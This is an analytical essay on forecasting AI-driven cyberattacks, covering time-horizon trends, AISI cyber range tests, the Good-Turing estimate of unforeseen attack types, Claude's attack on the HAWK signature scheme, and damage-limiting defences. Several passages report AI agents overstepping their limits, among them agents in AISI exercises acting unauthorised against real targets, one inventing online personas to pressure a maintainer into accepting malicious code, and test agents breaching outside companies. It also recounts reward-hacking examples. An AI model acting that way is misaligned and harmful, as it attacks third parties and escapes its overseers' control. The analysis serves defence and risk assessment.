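Single results are hard to turn into a forecast, so researchers also measure time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, where length means the time a skilled person needs. An agent with an eight-hour horizon at a 50% success rate completes about half of the tasks that would take a specialist a working day. The agent itself may take much less or more time.

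If the horizon starts at *H₀* and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

*H(t)* = *H₀* × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Going from 8 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes about 4.4 doublings. Those would take about 35 months if the time horizon doubles every 8 months and about 18 if it doubles every 4, so the forecast depends heavily on the doubling time.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months at 80% reliability, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted. AISI could not yet tell whether this was a new trend or a one-time jump, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

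The starting value is AISI's estimate of the cyber horizon around the middle of 2025, which was 1 hour 20 minutes at 50% reliability. A newer but rougher estimate comes from the May version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones, a 20-hour task, in 6 of 10 attempts. If that task were typical, the model's horizon would be somewhere near 20 hours.

| Starting value | Doubling time | Time to reach 167 hours | Date |
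|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour 20 minutes, mid-2025 | 8 months | 56 months | Early 2030 |
| 1 hour 20 minutes, mid-2025 | 4.7 months | 33 months | Spring 2028 |
| 20 hours, May 2026 | 8 months | 24 months | Spring 2028 |
| 20 hours, May 2026 | 4.7 months | 14 months | Summer 2027 |

The last two rows are less trustworthy than the first two because they rest on one range with a deliberately weak route and on an estimate that a person would need 20 hours. In April, AISI also let models use up to 100 million tokens on its ranges, 40 times the limit behind its 4.7-month figure, and models do better with more tokens. The second row is also flawed because it combines a starting value at 50% reliability with a doubling time at 80%. The error may be small, since AISI's earlier estimate of the doubling time was the same at both levels.

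### When a HACCA might arrive

The paper that proposed the term HACCA, for an agent that could match top criminal or state groups, used the same formula to estimate that such agents would arrive between 2028 and 2030. It assumes that a HACCA would need a horizon of about one working month, taken as 192 hours, at 50% reliability, and it extends two trends, one for each kind of ability the agent would need.

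They projected agents' ability to run the operation itself from METR's measurements of software engineering. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had a horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes, and doubling every seven months would bring it to 192 hours in late 2028. For the hacking, they used AISI's horizon of 1 hour 20 minutes and its original doubling time of 8 months, which gave a date in the second quarter of 2030. They called the result a rough sketch and warned that the trends might not last.

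With AISI's newer doubling time of 4.7 months, hacking ability reaches 192 hours in about April 2028, much earlier than before and ahead of software engineering. A HACCA needs both abilities, so its forecast date is the later of the two. The proposers' own method now gives late 2028 instead of a range that runs to 2030.

There are good reasons to expect it later than that. A one-month horizon may be too short for a system meant to work against well-defended networks, and reaching six months would take another 2.6 doublings, or 12 to 18 months. A 50% success rate may also be too low, because some moves in an attack allow only one try. At 80% reliability, GPT-5.2's horizon falls to 55 minutes, a loss of nearly three doublings. The proposers also point out that the two sets of tasks leave out some abilities a HACCA would need, such as staying hidden for a long time and coordinating many copies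 of itself. A HACCA would not be possible until the slowest of these abilities had developed.

The newest range results are a reason to expect it sooner, because models have been completing AISI's ranges and exceeding its trend. Cheap retries also help when a failed attempt doesn't hurt the operation. On balance, hacking skill looks less and less likely to be what limits a HACCA, and the main uncertainty is now whether it could keep an operation going.

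### What tests leave out

AISI's ranges have had no security team. Zero Energy ran automated protection, but no person or AI investigated alerts and responded to them. With active defenders, every retry would be another chance to get caught. The agent in the retry calculation, which succeeds 80% of the time and gets three tries at each of 32 steps, has a 77% chance of completing them all. If each try also carries a 2% chance that a defender notices the agent and throws it out, that falls to about 35%. An agent that works by trial and error would lose more to alert defenders than a careful human intruder would.

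Tests are also short. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted less than a day, while the SolarWinds espionage operation lasted roughly nine to fifteen months. In that time the victim replaces machines, changes passwords and installs updates, and the intruder has to keep its access without being noticed. An agent that is excellent for 15 hours may or may not be able to do this.

The testers also supply everything the agent needs to run. AISI provided the computers, paid for the model and kept the agents off the internet, so its results don't show whether an agent could get money or servers for itself. Black and colleagues tested some of these abilities in *RepliBench* (2025). Their agents could rent computing power from cloud companies but struggled to pass identity checks. Those models are long out of date, and newer ones may do better.

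In other ways the tests probably understate what attackers could do. Thesis9 reports that AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". A larger budget, better software around the model or a person steering it could each improve the results. Zorz points out that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. That would be very useful to know, because people still made some of the decisions in most of the serious attacks in which AI did much of the work.

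So far, attackers seem to use much less than the best models can do. In November, Ollie Whitehouse (2026), the NCSC's chief technology officer, wrote in *CTO at NCSC Summary* that agents run by various groups were still finding simple, well-understood flaws. Most criminals don't need original security research while default passwords still work.

Benchmarks can be a poor guide to harm. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the AI research group Epoch AI, cites sceptics who noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back from general release because it considered the model too dangerous. Either OpenAI had launched a model roughly as dangerous, or the benchmarks missed part of what made a model dangerous.

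Differences in access also explain some of the gap. AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with tighter safeguards, and only approved security specialists get a version that refuses fewer requests. An attacker who wants the abilities AISI measured would have to get around those controls or wait for an open-weight model that matches them.

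In July AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at offensive tasks, and Kimi's results suggest that the gap has roughly held. If it persists, an open-weight model able to solve Zero Energy might appear between about March and June 2027, counting from GPT-6.2 Astra's launch in November, or earlier counting from GPT-6 Astra's. Kimi did not refuse any of AISI's tasks, and once people have downloaded a model, its maker can't take it back.

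## Why unforeseen attacks are likely

Nobody who has followed AISI's tests should be astonished if an open-weight model that can break into a well-protected network appears in 2027. Other developments may be harder to foresee. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier, Adkins and Evron, 2025) speculates about how AI might change attack and defence, and ends by warning that the biggest surprises might be "the ones we can't imagine yet".

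People can study how past attacks surprised them and check whether the reasons for expecting more surprises are sound, even though they can't list attacks nobody has imagined.

### Four kinds of surprise

An attack can surprise people because it comes sooner than they expected, uses a flaw they didn't know about, is of a kind they had never thought of, or comes from a source they didn't suspect.

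Attacks routinely come at unexpected times and exploit unexpected flaws. Every zero-day surprises the software's maker, even though the maker knows its software has flaws.

Surprises that involve a new kind of attack are much rarer. One example is Spectre, a weakness in computer processors that researchers disclosed in January 2018. Processors had long saved time by guessing which instructions would come next, and the researchers showed that wrong guesses could leak secrets such as passwords. Nearly all fast processors made such guesses, so researchers kept finding related flaws for years. Criminals don't seem to have made much use of these flaws, and a new kind of attack can be possible for a long time without anyone finding it worth the effort.

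| Surprise in | What people knew beforehand | Example | What they could still prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | The kind of attack, but not when it would come | Google's report of a "fully automated" attack in November 2026 | The same defences, sooner |
| Particular flaw | That the software had flaws | PHP2Shell | Fast updates |
| Kind of attack | Neither the flaw nor the technique | Spectre | Measures that limit the damage |
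| Source | The technique, but not who or what would use it | The break-in at Hugging Face by agents in an OpenAI test | Defences that work against any intruder |

An attack is unforeseen if either its kind or its source was missing from published forecasts. An attack that is surprising only in its date or the particular flaw it exploits therefore doesn't count, however much harm it does.

The argument that unforeseen attacks are likely has four premises:

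1. The attacks people know about are a small sample of the possible ones.
2. AI can search for new attacks cheaply and without human habits.
3. The systems under attack keep changing.
4. Forecasters mostly extend what they already know.

The first three points are reasons to think that new attacks exist and that a person or AI agent will find them, and the fourth is a reason to think that forecasters won't have named them in advance.

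### How much a sample misses

Statisticians have a way to estimate how much a sample has missed. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had broken codes during the Second World War. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next observation is of a new type ≈ *n₁* / *N*

where *N* is the number of observations so far and *n₁* is the number of types that have turned up exactly once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst sorts 100 attacks into types, and 12 of the types contain a single attack each. The next attack then has about a 12% chance of being of a new type.

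To see why this works, suppose one of the 100 attacks is hidden at random. There is a 12% chance that it is one of the 12 one-offs, in which case its type doesn't appear among the other 99. An analyst who has seen all 100 attacks is in almost the same position with the next one, so the chance that its type is new is also about 12%.

If the chance that an attack is of a new type stayed near 12%, the chance of at least one new type in the next ten attacks would be 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%.

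Marcel Böhme applied this idea to software testing in *STADS* (2018). Testers often feed a program enormous numbers of random inputs and watch what it does. Böhme treated each input like an animal caught in a trap and each behaviour like a species. If many behaviours have appeared only once, there are probably more to find. The estimated chance that the next input will reveal a new behaviour is useful even if the tests have found no flaw. Triggering a flaw for the first time would be a new behaviour, so the chance of finding a flaw can't be higher than the chance of finding any new behaviour.

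A tester can record every input. Nobody records every attack, and attackers don't behave like random inputs, which upsets the estimate in several ways.

Criminals who find one route blocked look for another, which makes a new type of attack more likely than the record suggests. The estimate leaves this out because it assumes that the next attack comes from the same mix as the last hundred. The problem exists even in the laboratory, where some test programs adjust to their own earlier results. Böhme and colleagues address the resulting bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021).

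Criminals also copy each other. If they repeat the most common of the 100 attacks another 100 times, *N* becomes 200 and the estimate falls to 6%. The lower estimate is correct for the next attack, because a larger share of attacks are now copies, but just as many new types may still appear each year.

Selective reporting can make the estimate too high or too low. Suppose companies publish all 12 one-offs but only a quarter of the other attacks. The real total would be 12 + 4 × 88 = 364, and one-offs would make up about 3% of attacks, not 12%. But security software is best at recognising what it has seen before, so investigators may be missing the strangest attacks, and the estimate could also be too low. John Hultquist of Google said that for every zero-day his analysts can trace to AI, "there are probably many more out there" (Axios, *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns*,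 2026).

The biggest difficulty is deciding what counts as a type. With only a few broad types, such as "phishing" and "malware", a hundred attacks will include no one-offs, and the estimate will be 0%. If every difference in the code makes a new type, all 100 will be one-offs and the estimate will be 100%. The method gives a useful number only after people agree on the categories, and much of the argument about cyberattacks is over what those categories should be.

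So the estimate gives the premise limited support. A record full of one-offs would be evidence of more to come, but the published cases alone don't give a reliable percentage. The estimate also doesn't measure what attackers would gain. The known attacks could be a tiny sample of the possible ones and still include most of those worth a criminal's time.

### Cheap search by something that isn't human

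The idea that AI will search differently from people is older than ChatGPT. In *The Coming AI Hackers*, Schneier (2021) argued that AI systems consider more solutions than people do and, more importantly, "more types of solutions". People can keep only a few things in mind at once. They also know what is normal, so they rule out many options without noticing, which an AI system with a goal but little sense of context doesn't do.

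His examples are funny and fairly convincing. In a simulated football match, an AI that was supposed to score against a goalkeeper learned to kick the ball out of play, because the goalkeeper then had to throw it back in and left the goal open. A programmer rewarded a robot vacuum cleaner for not hitting its bumper sensors, and it learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors on the back.

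Schneier (2026) returned to the argument in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, after five years of progress. Finding a new hack used to take a person with expertise, creativity, time and luck, and fear of punishment or a bad reputation held some people back. Schneier wrote that AI systems "aren't bound by the constraints that limit people". He uses "hacking" broadly enough to include finding loopholes in tax law, and some of his worries have nothing to do with breaking into computers.

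The predictions that can be checked in Schneier's older essay look good. In 2016, a program called Mayhem came last against human teams in a hacking contest. Schneier guessed in 2021 that AI would routinely beat such teams in less than a decade, but that entirely autonomous attacks were years away. Both predictions are about how capable AI would become, so they don't test whether it searches in ways people don't.

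The best-documented test of that comes from cryptography. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message or program comes from its claimed sender. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), a team including researchers in Leiden and at the Dutch institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica designed it to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for an American government standard and had passed two rounds of expert review over two years.

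In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK that Claude Mythos Preview found in about 60 hours of work, with occasional guidance from one researcher. The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength, so users would need keys twice as long for the same security. Breaking the smallest version had seemed to require about 2⁶⁴ units of work, but the new attack needed 2³⁸, about 67 million times less. Larger versions were still impractical to break, and nobody had deployed HAWK, so no real system was in danger. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

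HAWK is strong evidence that AI makes searching for attacks cheap. The search cost roughly $100,000, which would pay for about ten weeks of a Google specialist's time at the $500,000 a year that Rodriguez and colleagues used. Two years of attention from experts around the world is worth far more, and the researcher who guided Claude was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

Claude's attack is weaker evidence that AI searches without human habits. Earlier researchers had already proved that a certain hidden symmetry would make an attack possible if anyone could find it, and Claude found it. The particular flaw was a surprise, but people had described that kind of flaw in advance. Anthropic itself calls the finding an "expected result", because the purpose of the competition was to expose weak candidates. People working without AI have also produced late surprises, such as breaking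 SIKE, another candidate in the same long effort to replace today's cryptography, in an hour on a laptop.

Claude also sometimes gave up too easily, perhaps because it had learned from human writing what humans consider hopeless. Two copies of the model looked at the idea that led to the HAWK attack, and one dismissed it too early. When another researcher asked for a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, Claude at first replied that there was nothing left to find because so many people had studied it. The researcher had to push several times before Claude found a method 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one.

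Specialists disagree about how good AI might become at breaking ciphers. In *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis*, Schneier (2026) noted in October that the cryptographer Matthew Green thought AI might vastly outperform people. Schneier was more hopeful, because cryptographers tend to make ciphers stronger than they need to be.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing which types of vulnerabilities people discover and how quickly they discover them. Greig reported that new disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reported that the flaws AI found were more likely to allow remote code execution, which means running commands on someone else's computer over a network.

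This doesn't confirm Schneier's argument, because remote code execution is one of the oldest and best-known dangers in computing, and a different mix of familiar flaws isn't a new kind of flaw. The mix could also reflect which software people choose to examine with AI, since a researcher looking for a serious flaw will choose software where a flaw would do serious harm. Greig notes that many of this year's disclosures came from a handful of companies, including Oracle and Totolink, which makes software for routers. Attackers exploit AI-found flaws no more often than others, according to VulnCheck's figures.

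The flaw in the administration tool that criminals planned to exploit in May 2026 fits the argument better. According to The Next Web, ordinary scanners look for crashes and dangerous flows of data, so they miss contradictions like the one in the tool's login rules. A language model can compare what the developer intended with what the code does. Careful human reviewers can do that too, but they can't review every program. The practical effect of AI may be that code no human would have bothered to check now gets a similarly careful reading.

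### New things to attack

A record of past attacks can't contain attacks on systems that didn't exist yet. That is a further problem for the Good-Turing estimate, which assumes that the population stays the same while the sample grows.

AI agents are the clearest recent example, because they need their own accounts and passwords to work. Koch lists agents' credentials, memory, tools and connections to other services as possible targets. Thieves already steal the keys to AI accounts.

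Forecasters did see part of this coming:

- In 2018, Brundage, Avin and colleagues described attacks on AI systems, such as corrupting the data a system learns from or showing it an image designed to fool it.
- In 2021, Schneier wrote of a future in which AI systems hack other AI systems.
- In 2025, Britain's NCSC predicted attacks on organisations' AI systems.
- In May 2026, Koch named agents and their accounts specifically.

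Forecasts became more specific as AI systems came into use. In 2018, forecasters worried mostly about attackers tricking a system into a wrong answer, for example about what was in a picture. Few AI accounts with large monthly bills existed then for thieves to steal. The forecasts were right in general terms eight years early, but a company that prepared only for the attacks they described would have protected its image classifiers and left its access keys unprotected.

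The systems that attackers target are clearly changing, but this is weaker evidence that unforeseen attacks are likely than it seems. Attackers can use old methods to steal new targets such as AI accounts. A change in the target always changes the details of attacks, but it produces a new kind of attack only if the new system can fail in a way that older ones couldn't.

An agent may be such a system, because it can do harm without an attacker taking it over. Koch treats this as a separate danger, which arises when a company's own agents have too much freedom, unclear goals or weak checks. Koch lists mostly internal consequences, such as leaked data and unwanted changes to the company's systems. In July, two months after Koch's paper, OpenAI's agents broke into a different company.

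### What forecasters missed in 2026

If forecasters mostly extend what they know, they should predict kinds of attack well and breaks from the past badly. The forecasts from 2018 to 2025 broadly fit that pattern, predicting the kinds of attack better than their dates. Koch's forecast, published in May 2026, is a useful addition because it is so recent. It sets out separate expectations for each of three periods.

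| Period, counted from May 2026 | What Koch expected | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First 6 months | Better phishing, faster use of stolen passwords and published flaws | All of it |
| 6 to 18 months | Partly autonomous reconnaissance, attacks on AI agents and accounts | Partly autonomous reconnaissance in 2025, theft of AI access keys by August 2026 |
| 18 to 36 months | More attackers able to run long campaigns, skilled attackers using AI to find flaws and write exploits | Criminals with an AI-written exploit in May, exploit_agent in November |

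Koch predicted the right developments but expected many of them later than they happened, in one case by more than a year. The predicted periods may refer to when each change becomes common, and a few striking cases don't make something common. Koch also warned against exaggeration, and such caution is reasonable if so many earlier predictions about AI attacks came true late. Still, one would expect this pattern from someone who projected existing trends forward at roughly the same speed.

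The bigger surprises in 2026 were about where attacks came from, and one occurred in AISI's own tests. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) reports that AISI ran a single hacking exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, about 8%, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project by inventing several people online and using them to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer noticed and refused.

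Somebody had already used invented people to pressure the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, in a case that came to light in March 2024. The new element was the source, a test run by a government institute that exists to make AI safer. The Record, a news site, reported a similar case in September, in which Google's Gemini breached three companies during a security test.

Schneier predicted this in 2021, at least in outline. He wrote that a person might tell an AI to hack a system, or that an AI might do so "naturally, albeit inadvertently" while pursuing some other goal. He thought the accidental version was more dangerous because people might never find out. He now calls this genie behaviour, after the genies in stories who grant wishes in ways that nobody wanted. By a strict reading of the definition, even the break-in at Hugging Face was not an unforeseen attack, because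 Schneier had named its source in a published forecast.

That reading makes the definition too easy to satisfy, because when thousands of people publish predictions, someone will have mentioned almost anything. Schneier didn't say which companies' agents would do this, against whom, or in what decade it would start to matter, and none of the usual threat lists gave Hugging Face a reason to prepare for an AI company's tests. The useful comparison is with the forecasts that defenders used for planning. The NCSC's assessment, for instance, was about what attackers would do with AI.

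The 2026 record therefore gives the argument mixed support. There were surprises in timing and in the particular flaw, and important ones in source, but no public case is clearly a new kind of attack. For now, anyone who expects one is relying on the argument and on older examples such as Spectre.

### The case for worrying about ordinary attacks

*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, argues against dwelling on unforeseen attacks. Jiwon Lim, a former CSIS intern, wrote it after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Lim calls fears of AI-driven autonomous attacks understandable but misplaced. In Lim's view, the urgent problem is that AI makes existing attacks faster, cheaper and easier for more people.

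The security company CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks by AI-using adversaries in 2025 than in 2024. Lim, who cites this figure, points out that most of these attacks used existing methods. AI has changed how long they take, which Lim calls "a change in timelines, not in type". The groups that gain most are mid-level ones that know enough to check what an AI gives them but used to lack the staff to work at scale.

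Attackers also rarely need anything new. In 2025, 82% of the intrusions that investigators detected involved no malware. Weaknesses in how organisations check people's identities played a part in almost 90% of the cases that the security company Palo Alto Networks investigated. In one of Lim's examples, a single operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to breach nine Mexican government agencies and personally directed every stage.

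Publicly reported AI intrusions also fit known categories. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* sorts everything the GTG-1002 attackers did into 26 entries in its catalogue. According to a summary of Anthropic's September 2026 report, quoted in Schneier's *On Anthropic's AI Misuse Report* (2026), agents did more and more of the work while humans picked targets, set goals and reviewed important results.

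Finally, defenders can search for flaws too, and unlike attackers, they are allowed to change the software. Schneier expects AI to find and fix flaws before products go on sale, and can imagine a future without accidental vulnerabilities. He thinks deliberately hidden ones will remain a contest between AI that hides them and AI that looks for them. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage, nine that defenders do, and 48 other claims about cyber conflict. He considered how AI would affect each and found no single answer to whether AI would help attackers or defenders more.

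Most of this is persuasive, but some of it quickly became outdated. Lim wrote that autonomous attacks "remain largely aspirational", which was a fair description in the spring, before the July break-in at Hugging Face. Lim also expected people to remain central to directing AI, but nobody directed the agents in that break-in to attack anyone. Lim's argument is about what criminals need, so it can't rule out attacks by agents whose owners are not criminals.

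The catalogue is weaker evidence than it looks, because an attack can fit it after the event even if no reader of the catalogue would have expected that attack. An analyst who has to file an action somewhere will usually find an entry that fits, and MITRE adds entries when none does. One of the 26 covers obtaining AI for use in an attack, which MITRE would have had little reason to list when few attackers had any use for AI.

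The claim that attackers rarely need new methods also depends on how badly organisations protect themselves. If most organisations closed the easy ways in, some criminals would look for new ones. Better defence against ordinary attacks should therefore increase the share of attacks that are new, even as total harm falls.

Lim and Schneier disagree less than their titles suggest. Ordinary attacks may well do most of the damage over the next few years while some attack from an unexpected source also causes serious harm. They disagree about how much time and money to spend on the unexpected one. Lim is right that governments shouldn't build policy around one imagined catastrophe after another, because people can always imagine more.

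### Can anyone test the claim?

The claim that some attacks will surprise us is nearly impossible to refute, because a year without surprises might be followed by a year with one. It is also hard to confirm, since a sceptic can usually find an old forecast that mentioned something like the surprising attack.

For a fair test, researchers would have to decide in advance, perhaps at the start of a year, which forecasts to include and how closely an attack has to match one. The set should include the forecasts that governments and large companies use for planning, and leave out the millions of stray remarks on the internet. At the end of the year, judges who had no part in the forecasts would review a sample of incidents and mark those that matched none of the chosen forecasts.

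The result could go against the argument. If the judges found no unmatched incidents among 200, the true share would probably be below 1.5%, using the standard rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of cases when none are found. Several years of such results would be good evidence that forecasters can name nearly everything that gets reported. If the judges found ten unmatched incidents, the share would be around 5%, and a planner would have a reason to keep some resources in reserve.

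The test would still miss attacks that nobody detected. It would also count all incidents equally, treating a false tip to the police the same as a nationwide power cut. And a low share of unforeseen attacks wouldn't make the risk small. If 2% of attacks are unforeseen and an organisation faces 50 serious attempts over several years, the chance that at least one is unforeseen is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

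Until someone runs such a test, the claim that unforeseen attacks are likely is a reasonable expectation with some support. The support is strongest for attacks from unexpected sources, since several happened within a few months in 2026, and weakest for entirely new kinds of attack, where the evidence is mostly an argument about how AI might search for them.

### Preparing for a known harm by unknown means

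To do much harm, an attack has to expose data, alter data or stop a system from working, whatever its method. Defenders can prepare for each of these outcomes even when they can't foresee the attack that would cause it.

| Harm | What limits it whatever the method |
|---|---|
| Exposed data | Keep less of it, and let each account read only what it needs |
| Altered records or payments | Keep separate copies to compare, and confirm changes by another route |
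| Stopped systems | Keep backups out of an intruder's reach, and practise restoring them |

None of these measures works against every attack. A backup works very well against an attacker who destroys files but doesn't help against one who publishes them. The measures are also less exciting than a new detection system, and staff have to maintain them for years when nothing seems to be happening. Koch argues that tested backups and recovery exercises matter more as attacks become faster, because no organisation can prevent every intrusion.

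CSIS recommends several layers of protection so that a single flaw can't compromise everything. Many of the most damaging exploits that Mythos Preview produced chained several flaws together, and each link gives defenders another chance to notice the attack. If an attack has five steps and defenders have an independent 20% chance of noticing each one, they have a 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, chance of noticing at least one. In practice the layers aren't independent, since a mistake in one monitoring system can hide several steps at once. But defenders can make this calculation without knowing in advance which flaws the attacker will use.

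Who or what is behind an attack matters even less to these defences. An access limit works the same way against a spy, a thief or an AI agent trying to do well in a test. The source matters afterwards, when the victim has to work out whom to call and what the intruder wanted.

For some software, defenders can do more than limit damage. In November 2026, Schneier's blog described how Google DeepMind researchers had used AI to prove mathematically that parts of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages for Signal and WhatsApp, have the security properties their designers intended. Over four weeks, AI agents wrote more than six million lines of proof, which a program checked automatically. People had to look closely at only about 1% of the code. The researchers found no new flaws, but the method did catch known flaws in older versions.

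Ordinary testing shows only that a program survived the attacks somebody tried. A proof covers every attack within its assumptions, so it is one of the few defences that can stop attacks nobody has foreseen. But people choose those assumptions. The proof for Signal covers only some of Signal's guarantees, and it doesn't protect someone whose phone has been stolen or who sends a secret to the wrong person.
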